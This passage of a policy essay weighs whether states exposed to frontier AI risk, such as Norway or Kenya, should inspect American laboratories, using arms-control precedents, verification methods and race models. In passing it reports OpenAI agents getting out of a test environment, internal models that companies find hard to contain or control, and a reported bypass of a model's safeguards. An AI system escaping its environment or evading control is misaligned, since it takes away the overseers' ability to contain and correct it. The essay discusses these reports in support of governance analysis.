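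Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could each station up to thirty inspectors at one of the other's plants for up to thirteen years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Inspectors could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. At Votkinsk, American inspectors measured and weighed any rail car large enough to hold a banned missile, then used an X-ray scanner to image the second stage inside its canister. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and have it opened. The Soviets did not know in advance which one it would be, so hiding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister always risked detection.

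The host also controlled the inspectors' movements. In a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, an American nurse at Votkinsk described thirty people living on about one hectare. They had to ask a day in advance to leave, often without success, and they always had an escort.

The arrangement nearly broke down in March 1990. Soviet officials were concerned about the scanner, including how the Americans stored its data on magnetic tape, and would not let the inspectors use it on a missile that was leaving the plant. After more than a week, three missiles left the American area without a scan, though inspectors looked inside the canister of one and examined the rail cars of the other two by hand. The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet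 concerns without weakening the scanner. It was running by the end of the month.

This worked because the inspectors had to answer a very narrow question, and both governments had agreed on the instrument that would answer it. AI is harder to inspect in one respect, because a model can leave over a network instead of by rail, as a missile must, and a dangerous training run needn't leave the building at all. But the network connections of a laboratory that tests dangerous agents also form a perimeter. Inspectors could check that the test machines have no link to the internet without seeing the model that runs on them.

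Votkinsk was also an arrangement between two rivals that could each retaliate. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties. Under bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in 47 percent. Norway and Kenya would need an institution's inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed rules for how inspectors should behave inside a secret site.

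### Managed access at chemical sites

Any member of the convention may demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries it out under rules of managed access, which let the inspected state shield its secrets but still require it to show that it complies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the following procedure.

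1. The accusing state names the site and the rule that it thinks the host is breaking. The OPCW's director-general chooses the inspectors, who may not be nationals of either state.
2. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. No later than 12 hours after they arrive, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
3. If the host rejects the boundary that the accuser drew, it proposes another that encloses the whole of the first, and the two sides negotiate. If they still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's boundary stands.
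4. The host must let the inspectors inside the original boundary within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The two sides negotiate what they may see there.
5. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals or their traces are present. It may have the inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random, or in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.
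6. If the host hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show that it isn't using it for the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

The inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods and may not keep irrelevant material. The host may take measures to protect its national security, but not to conceal a violation.

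The restriction on samples is especially useful for AI. A chemist learns whether the plant has handled sarin but not what else it makes, and a test on a model could likewise return only a pass or a fail. The 108-hour timetable would be less useful. Chemicals leave traces on walls and in drains that a plant may not be able to hide in that time, but a developer could delete a model or send it elsewhere much faster, and a record of departing lorries would not show either.

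The United States accepted these rules, but the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets the president refuse any inspection that he determines may threaten national security. If the owner of a site doesn't consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. No sample may leave the country for analysis, according to OpenJurist's *22 USC 6724*. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the treaty's supporters think blocking a challenge inspection violates a basic premise of the convention. They have a good case, because a government with an illegal stockpile could also say that an inspection threatened its security.

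No president has had to use this power against a challenge inspection. As of July 2025, no state had requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Inspectors train for them and regularly visit declared plants under milder rules, but nobody has tried the six steps above on a government suspected of cheating. Arms Control Today's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* partly blamed the United States, which in the first four years did not meet all its own obligations or request a challenge inspection of another state. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states hold back when the suspect has a powerful protector. For AI, they propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

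### What an inspector could take from an AI laboratory

The weights are the most serious thing to lose, because a thief can strip out the model's safeguards and can't be made to give the weights back. But they are also the easiest secret to keep from an inspector. They fill a file far too large to memorise, so an inspector can't take them without a device or a network connection. The antennas in Iraq are a reason to be strict about what inspectors bring in and connect to.

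*Training methods* are less dangerous but much harder to protect. An idea that took a company a year to find may fit on one page, and an inspector can memorize it. It would help only someone with enough chips to use it, more likely a rival laboratory than a terrorist, and its value fades as others discover the same thing. The leak could happen years after the inspection, if a rival hires the inspector. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare the $80,000 to $130,000 a year that international inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers may earn at frontier companies. They also note that OPCW inspectors must leave after seven years.

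*Discovered vulnerabilities* are flaws that a model has found in other people's software. Until the flaws are repaired, an attacker could use a list of them within hours to break into hospitals and banks. Afterwards, the list is nearly useless against up-to-date systems. An inspector rarely needs the list. Knowing that the model found forty serious flaws in a week may be enough to judge how dangerous it is, and the details should go to whoever maintains the software.

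*Evaluation results* range from harmless to very sensitive. The public should probably know that a model failed a test of whether it refuses to help with biological weapons, but the exact wording that made it fail could help a terrorist. Results can also reveal to a rival government how far ahead the host is, or where the host's defences are weak.

So the worst loss is fairly easy to prevent, and the hardest one to prevent is mainly commercial and strategic. Exposed states have their own reasons to care about the worst loss. If the woman with the dynamite has a broken lock, her neighbours don't want burglars to learn about it from the fire inspector's report.

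### The American directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, a US Commerce Department directive cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, treating even ordinary use of a model as something to keep from foreigners. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Public access to Fable returned on 30 June, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

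The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic believed the concern was about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Rasser reports that Amazon's researchers had apparently found the bypass, but that it is unclear whether anyone independent confirmed it. The episode is therefore poor evidence that foreign users endangered American security, but it does show what the government can do when it believes they are a danger.

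Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. As worded, the directive shut out these testers along with everyone else, although they were among the people best able to check whether the alleged flaw was serious. An inspector might need to see much more than a customer. If Washington can withdraw a customer's access on a Friday afternoon, an exposed state cannot rely on an inspection agreement made only with the company.

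It would also need a promise from the American government, in a form that would still hold after a scare. The directive required a licence for foreign access rather than banning it outright, so a treaty could give named inspectors a standing licence. Even simple promises of this kind need following up. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to give inspectors two-year visas, but by May 2025, according to the OPCW, about a quarter of members had still not properly arranged this.

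The legal basis of the directive is also in doubt. Rasser cites an analysis on the *Harvard Law Review* blog, according to which the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server. He would replace such orders with an agency that reviews the security of frontier models under a statute and works towards mutual recognition with allies. Allies could then rely on each other's reviews without sending people into each other's laboratories. This would reveal few secrets, but it would not help Kenya unless Kenya counted as an ally.

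European law already provides for such reviews. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the published powers of the EU's AI Office with a White House executive order of early June. The order planned a voluntary preview of new models for the US government alone, with a classified threshold for which models it covers. RUSI also reports that there is no agreed definition of "appropriate access" for evaluators, and that laboratories are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Developers may therefore have reasons unrelated to espionage for keeping a regulator out.

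### Copying a model through its answers

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

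The accusation supports the security objection in one way, because it suggests that rivals want American capabilities badly enough to take them on a large scale and would probably try to recruit or deceive inspectors too. But the companies allegedly copied those capabilities through the product that the laboratories sell, so keeping Norwegian inspectors out of the building would not have stopped them. The objection should count only the extra leaks that inspectors would cause.

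Evaluators could cause such a leak by asking an unreleased model a great many questions and taking the answers home. A sensible rule would let them take their conclusions, but not the model's answers, out of the laboratory.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six staff of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organisations publish independently,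 but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The two companies judged the access worthwhile, even though they have more to lose from a leak than almost anyone. This is strong evidence against the view that any outsider inside a laboratory is an intolerable risk.

Secrets are harder to protect from a foreign government's inspector, though, than from an evaluator the company chooses. The company can presumably stop working with an evaluator that leaks, and evaluators need other laboratories' trust to get future work. An evaluator in California who sells a secret can go to prison there, while international inspectors usually have immunity from the host's courts, so that the host can't threaten them. A government can also order its own officials to hand over what they have seen. Nationality alone matters less than these controls. OpenAI admitted Apollo Research even though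 it was founded in London.

The same controls make private evaluators less convincing to outsiders. The company picks its examiner, sets or negotiates the scope, and decides what counts as confidential. An exposed state that reads a redacted report can't tell whether a redaction hides a training method or an embarrassing accident. The chemical rules suggest a remedy, since a host that hides something must show its innocence by other means. A company could let a second evaluator, appointed by a neutral body, read the hidden passage and confirm that it contains nothing about an unreported danger. Norway would then have that assurance without learning the secret.

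### Checks that reveal little

Technical methods might reduce the need for trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys how the United States and China might check each other's compliance, assuming that each would use all the resources of a state to cheat. The main methods differ a good deal in what they would expose.

| Method | What it confirms | What it exposes | Readiness in 2024 |
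|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site and installing cameras | Declared chips stay in their data centre | The size and layout of the site | Ready if the host grants access |
| Chips that report their own location | Roughly where the chips are | Little else | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The groups can't easily train a large model together | The wiring, but no code | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
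| Re-running part of the declared work | The developer's log of its computing is true | Code and data, inside a data centre that both sides trust | Needs such a data centre, which is hard to build |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | The chip does the work that the developer declared | In principle, only whether it complies | One version possible in under two years |
| Running an agreed test in a sealed part of a chip | The test ran on the right model | The result | Simple versions close, but perhaps not safe from state hackers |
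| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Almost anything that staff know | Whatever they choose to tell | Ready, with strong precedent |

Most of the inspection methods that would expose the fewest secrets weren't ready, and Scher and Thiergart expected the great majority of the approaches they studied to need years of research. Physical access can often replace the missing technology, but then the host has to let inspectors in. A host that wants to protect its secrets therefore has a reason to fund this research early, because if it waits until an accident makes inspection urgent, only the cruder methods will be available.

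The survey also mostly covers how much computing a country uses, which is only a rough guide to danger. Nobody could have learned from a log of chip use that OpenAI's agents could get out of their test environment. Scher and Thiergart chose computing because nobody yet knows how to verify most of what one would like to know about a model's safety. Sealed testing has the same weakness, because it can prove that a test ran on the right model but not that the test was a good one.

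Slow connections deserve more attention than the others because they can improve security. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the data centre's only outgoing link carries one megabyte a second. A thief would need about 23 days to copy them without interruption, and somebody would probably notice. An inspector who measured that link every month would learn almost nothing about how the company trains its models, but would give the host and the exposed states evidence that the weights are hard to steal. In a case like this, inspection could lower both of the risks that the security objection treats as a trade-off.

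### The price of each degree of oversight

*Receiving information* poses little risk to the host if the host sends conclusions without the prompts, code and unrepaired flaws behind them. Much of this information could be public anyway. The risk grows with the detail, so a host may reasonably send a summary to every government and let a smaller group read the details under supervision.

*Notification of dangers* reveals even less, since a useful warning can leave out how the developer trained the agent. The only hard case is a warning that would reveal an unrepaired flaw. The host can then tell governments to disconnect the affected systems, and withhold the details itself until a repair is ready. Neither the spying in Iraq nor any of Mahley's reasons is relevant to an office that forwards such warnings.

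*Consultation* reveals sensitive plans because it takes place before the developer acts. To object to a training run, a foreign government has to know that it is planned, roughly how large it will be and what the developer expects the model to do. This information would be valuable to a rival. The host can reveal less by consulting only when a model is likely to cross an agreed threshold, and by describing safeguards more fully than methods. Some sensitive information still gets out, and the harm is greater if China is among the governments that the United States consults.

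The security risk of inspection depends on how much access the inspectors get. Counting chips, checking that test machines have no outside connection and measuring the speed of a cable all resemble the work at Votkinsk, and they reveal mainly the size of the site. Inspectors working inside the company with an employee's access would learn its training methods, so the host has a strong reason to refuse that access to officials of a rival state. Giving inspectors free access to the weights on their own equipment could cause the catastrophe that inspection is supposed to prevent. The security objection is decisive against this last kind of access, and an exposed state has as much reason to accept it as the host does.

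A veto reveals little beyond the existence of a model that somebody considers dangerous, but the people who use it need good evidence from inspections. An inspectorate could protect most secrets by telling them only that a model failed, but they would then have to trust its judgement on a decision that may cost the host billions. To see why the model failed, they would need the details that the host most wants to protect, and a body of 193 governments would not keep those details secret for long.

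## Whether foreign oversight would slow the safer developer

Oversight takes time even when nothing leaks, and a developer that waits for foreign officials may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Critics who fear slowing the safer developer rely on four premises:

1. One developer is safer than its closest rival.
2. The safer developer leads, but narrowly.
3. Foreign oversight would delay the safer developer and not the rival.
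4. Being overtaken would be worse than the risk that oversight removes.

These critics accept that frontier AI is dangerous, since otherwise it would hardly matter for safety who built it first. They usually regard American laboratories as the safer developers and Chinese ones as their rivals. The objection can also apply to two American companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but a rule that binds both would probably do little to change which one is ahead.

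### Which developer is safer

Anthropic makes the best-known argument for keeping a careful company in the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on how people build it, so a careful company can lower the risk for the whole industry. Other companies can adopt its published safety methods, and they copy its practices when they lose recruits to it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field. He rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

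The Race to the Top supports the objection less than it appears to, because Amodei expressly denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. A careful company leads by setting an example, which it can do under foreign inspection. Passing the inspections would probably make the example more convincing.

Many people deny that Anthropic sets a good example. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, launched a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point out that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. They counted more than a thousand signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories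 are safety researchers and others want AI to advance faster, so they probably don't all mean the same thing by "safe".

Six days later, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop.

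Neither the statement nor the report refutes premise 1, because a company can be unsafe and still be safer than its rival. But if the staff are right, the leader's own risk is high, so it has more to gain from oversight. The company's good opinion of itself is also poor evidence for the premise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

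The rival's record is mixed too. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the Chinese company Moonshot measured how well its new model could write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). It then deliberately reduced this ability before releasing the weights, which suggests that it is not indifferent to misuse. But Moonshot can't recall the weights if the precaution fails, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can switch off their closed models.

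A developer can also be safer for some people than for others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. An escaped system would endanger Iranians and Americans alike, but Iranians have little reason to think Anthropic is the safer developer with respect to deliberate use. Premise 1 is a plausible guess about accidents, but it is much less plausible as a claim about everyone's safety from attack.

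### How long the lead is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures closed models' lead over the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It does this by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so the figure depends a good deal on the date of measurement.

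The lead has not shrunk steadily. Raschka finds that DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, 95 days. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a similar estimate by Mozilla. Sometimes the lead looks smaller still. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points. Three of the leading American models had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, was ahead.

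The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more to a government worried about its hospitals. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in that area. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. If the Axios report is right, the American lead may be considerably longer than three months when those models are counted, unless Chinese companies are also holding back strong models.

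Computing power makes the lead more secure than the scores suggest. In November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The comparison covers only two sites, but Huawei also makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia. A developer with many more chips can make up some lost time by training faster afterwards.

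Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They think American technology companies have promoted the story of a race partly out of self-interest. They also point out that Washington has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd if it believes the race will decide who dominates the world. They may be right about China's intentions, but premise 2 doesn't depend on those intentions. A company three months behind can overtake a leader that stands still for a year, whether or not its government has decided to race.

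### Whether only one side would be delayed

Amodei has himself proposed slowing development, through a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The wait would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, faster and faster. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

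A 90-day wait would shorten a 93-day lead by less than 90 days, because the company's researchers could keep working with older models. If the new model would double the speed of research, 90 days without it would mean losing 45 days of progress at the faster speed, or about half the lead. If every generation had to wait, nearly all of the lead would be gone after two such waits.

That calculation assumes the rival keeps advancing at the same speed. If Chinese companies advance partly by distilling American models, as American officials say, slower American progress also gives them less to copy. A company that only copied could catch up but not overtake. Moonshot evidently does its own research, so this doesn't remove the danger, but the lead would probably shrink more slowly than the length of the delay suggests.

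Critics are right that exposed states can reach some developers more easily than others. A country that sets conditions for its own market has much less power over a model whose weights people can download for free, and China seems unlikely to admit inspectors. Premise 3 would be largely true if only American companies submitted to oversight, but false if China accepted the same rules.

Scher and colleagues want to halt work on superintelligence, but they take this problem seriously. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must cover every country, which is a much larger task than persuading Washington to accept inspectors.

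### An example with invented numbers

Premise 4 compares two risks, and an example with invented numbers shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose the leader's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 20 percent chance. The rival has a 10 percent chance of overtaking the leader, and the risk depends on who finishes first. The total risk is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%.

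Now suppose oversight cuts the leader's risk to 7 percent but makes the rival more likely to overtake. The total risk would be 7 percent if the rival never overtook and 20 percent if it always did. Oversight therefore lowers the total risk below 11 percent, its level without oversight, as long as the chance of being overtaken stays below (11 − 7)/(20 − 7), or about 31 percent. Even if that chance tripled from 10 to 30 percent, the total risk would still be slightly lower.

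Other assumptions give different limits:

| Assumption | Total risk without oversight | Oversight helps if the chance of being overtaken stays below |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 11% | 31% |
| Oversight cuts the leader's risk only to 9.5% | 11% | 14% |
| The rival's risk is 50% | 14% | 16% |
| The rival's risk is 12% | 10.2% | 64% |
| The leader's risk is 18%, and oversight cuts it to 12.6% | 18.2% | 76% |
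| The rival accepts oversight too, which cuts its risk from 20% to 14% | 11% | 57% |

The objection is strongest when oversight achieves little or the rival is extremely reckless. It is much weaker when the two developers are about equally dangerous, so critics have to argue for premise 1 rather than assume it. Reciprocal oversight makes being overtaken less likely, because the rival slows down too, and also less dangerous. If the chance of being overtaken stayed at 10 percent, the total risk would fall to 7.7 percent.

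The leader can also make its rival safer without inspectors. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Methods for controlling AI could be worth sharing for the same reason, since nobody benefits when a rival loses control of its system.

The example so far includes only catastrophes. An American official might add that a Chinese victory would be bad even if the system worked perfectly, because China could then dominate other countries. Suppose this would be a quarter as bad as a catastrophe. Being overtaken would then be as bad as a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, which is the original 20 percent plus a quarter of the remaining 80 percent. The limit would fall from 31 percent to about 18 percent.

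But a Kenyan might fear American domination as much as Chinese domination. If domination by either country would be equally bad, the limit returns to 31 percent, because the extra harm is the same whoever wins. Host and exposed states can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether oversight is worth the delay.

A lead has dangers of its own. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that an adversary might take extreme preventive action if it thought that American AI threatened its survival, whether or not the threat was real. A lead also makes anyone safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. Rendall and colleagues discuss the argument of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead for extra safety work. They doubt that Washington would do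 so. If they are right, oversight may be one of the few ways to make the leader use its lead for safety.

### Formal models of a race

The worked example treats the developers' carefulness as fixed, whereas game theorists ask how careful competitors will choose to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams trying to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, so a team can make up for lack of skill by choosing less safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its level of safety. The teams also have a degree of enmity, from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

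The model's most surprising result is that information can increase the danger. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and μ is also 1, so that skill and caution count about equally. The equations give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and 67 percent if each team knows its own skill. A critic could use this against transparency, since rivals might learn from inspections how close the race is.

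However, the same equations offer some support for openness. Developers now test their own models extensively, so the useful comparison is between teams that know only their own skill and teams that know everyone's. With full enmity and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent in both cases. If μ is 1.5, it rises slightly, from 50 to 52 percent, when the teams learn each other's skill. But with enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, it falls from 56 to 42 percent, because a team that can see it is well ahead has no need to cut corners, whereas one that knows only its own weakness may cut them needlessly.

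Adding competitors also usually raises the risk of disaster. When enmity is full, μ is 1 and every team's skill is public, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 75 percent. This counts against the proposal that middle powers build their own frontier models, unless they would replace another team.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a different reason why openness helps. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate *g*, which is slower than full speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

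Whether the firms race or pace (keep level with safety) depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous it is to race from the point where safety has just kept up. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is not stable. In between, either can be stable. With *g* at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

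The middle range fits the situation critics fear, in which both firms would prefer to pace but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader that slows down until a determined racer catches up earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Secrecy makes agreement harder, because a firm that can hide its internal models has longer to build a lead before its rival responds. In part of the middle range, pacing lasts only if the firms reveal their progress soon enough.

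The two models give different results on openness because they treat time differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so knowing about a close rival can only tempt it to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch and respond to each other, so each can punish the other for breaking an agreement. Regular inspection reports are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, while a single leak about a rival's strength resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model.

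States may have different interests from firms. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or to pause work on superintelligence. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, while pausing carries none. The value of a safe victory is 1 and the cost of a catastrophe is *C*. If the states are equally capable and fairly certain what it takes to win, and the loser gets nothing, the formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once *C* exceeds about 1.6, but that a state will pause while the other races only if *C* exceeds about 8.9.

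Human extinction would surely be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, so on these assumptions a mutual pause should appeal to both governments. Reciprocity lowers the threshold from 8.9 to 1.6. But the threshold also depends on how dangerous governments think racing is. If they put the risk at 5 percent instead of 15, the threshold for a mutual pause rises to about 2.9.

When one state has a clear lead, its rival is harder to persuade. Suppose the leader would have an 80 percent chance of winning if both chose the same policy. By the same formulas, it would join a mutual pause at almost any value of *C*, but its rival would join only if *C* exceeded about 3.1, because the rival has more to gain from cutting corners while the leader waits. This is a precise version of the critics' worry, and it suggests that exposed states should put at least as much effort into persuading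 China as into persuading the United States.

Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until developers can build it safely, is one of the paper's authors. His involvement doesn't affect the algebra, but other assumptions give much more pessimistic results. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies conditions in which the players race however large the catastrophe would be. It warns that governments will rationally abandon safeguards if they think that coming second would be an infinite loss. Roussel and colleagues rule this out, because in their model a state can never lose more by coming second than it would have gained by winning.

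Rendall and colleagues argue qualitatively that a race between the United States and China carries three risks: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, or AI might escape human control. The first is the critics' own concern, and the other two are reasons for slowing down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why speed makes the third risk worse. When developers hurry from one level of capability to the next, researchers have less time to study the systems at each level, so safety research is less advanced when any given level is reached.

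None of these works can show that oversight by exposed states would reduce the risk, because they model only the racers. They include neither an inspector who visits both sides nor a bystander, such as a Kenyan, who could suffer from a disaster but has no chance of winning. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a catastrophe only because it would end their profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. The main point for an exposed state is that the firms leave out its losses, so a firm might rationally race even when the danger to everyone else would justify stopping it.

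Fudenberg and Koh also assume that each firm learns of its rival's progress, either at once or after a known delay. Nobody has measured enmity, effective hazard or *C* in the real world. The numbers help identify which assumptions matter, but a government can't use them to decide whether to admit inspectors next year.

### Developers who ask to go slower

The objection is made on behalf of developers who are themselves asking for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Fudenberg and Koh also cite an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. On 30 November, according to The Next Web, Altman and his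 colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

Companies would be unlikely to ask for a delay if they expected it to let a reckless rival dominate. They may have other motives. A slower pace could protect the companies already in front, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would have this effect. But Anthropic has also delayed its own next model without waiting for a law, which is harder to explain as an attack on competitors.

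Governments have moved in the same direction, though not as far. Twenty of them signed the September call for control, and China and the United States agreed to set up their incident channel. Amodei reports that a White House accord on superintelligence also recommends placing outside evaluators inside companies across the industry. That recommendation is in tension with Kratsios's refusal at the Security Council to constrain AI through global governance. The US government seems to accept that checks are worth some delay as long as Americans control them.

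This reply is limited because Amodei doesn't call for inspectors from countries such as Norway or Kenya. He wants democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace of AI development together, and he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. A critic can consistently support an American speed limit and oppose foreign oversight, for example because they trust American officials to lift the limit if China comes too close.

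Once such a speed limit exists, however, foreign oversight need not add much delay. If a developer is already waiting 60 days, outsiders can use those days to check that it is waiting and that its safety tests are sound. China would also find it easier to match an American slowdown if someone other than the Americans could confirm it. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, such evidence can determine whether the result is pacing or racing.

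### How long each form of oversight takes

Oversight doesn't always require a developer to wait for permission, though critics often speak as if it did. Under *notification*, a developer can report an escaped agent within an hour while its training runs continue, and the report takes far less time than dealing with the escape. *Receiving information* requires more preparation from the developer, but one that has already tested its model mostly has to send out existing results.

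Measures that cause little delay may not make the developer much safer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that progress is now so fast that transparency alone is no longer enough, and that governments must do more. Even so, a small benefit is worth having if the delay is close to zero. In the worked example, cutting the leader's risk from 10 to 9.5 percent without making the rival more likely to overtake would lower the total risk from 11 to about 10.6 percent. Warnings also limit the damage from an accident, a benefit not counted in the example.

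Consultation could be slow. The International Law Commission's articles give exposed states up to six months to respond before the host state decides, which is twice the lead that Raschka measured. That may be reasonable for a dam, but an American laboratory that waited six months before each training run might well lose its lead. Exposed states would have to accept a much shorter period, perhaps two weeks, or start the consultation while the developer was still preparing the run.

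Inspection need not stop the work. American inspectors at Votkinsk checked missiles at the gate while the plant kept making them, and inspectors could count chips or test a network connection while a model trained. If a developer had to stop until the inspectors finished, the delay would depend mainly on the number of inspectors and how quickly they had to report. A fixed deadline would prevent an understaffed agency from holding up a developer for months.

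The critics' case is strongest against a veto that binds only one side. If exposed states stopped the American leader indefinitely while its rival carried on, the rival would almost certainly overtake it, and the total risk in the example would rise from 11 percent to 20 percent. Exposed states would therefore make themselves less safe by using a veto against American laboratories before China had accepted the same rule.
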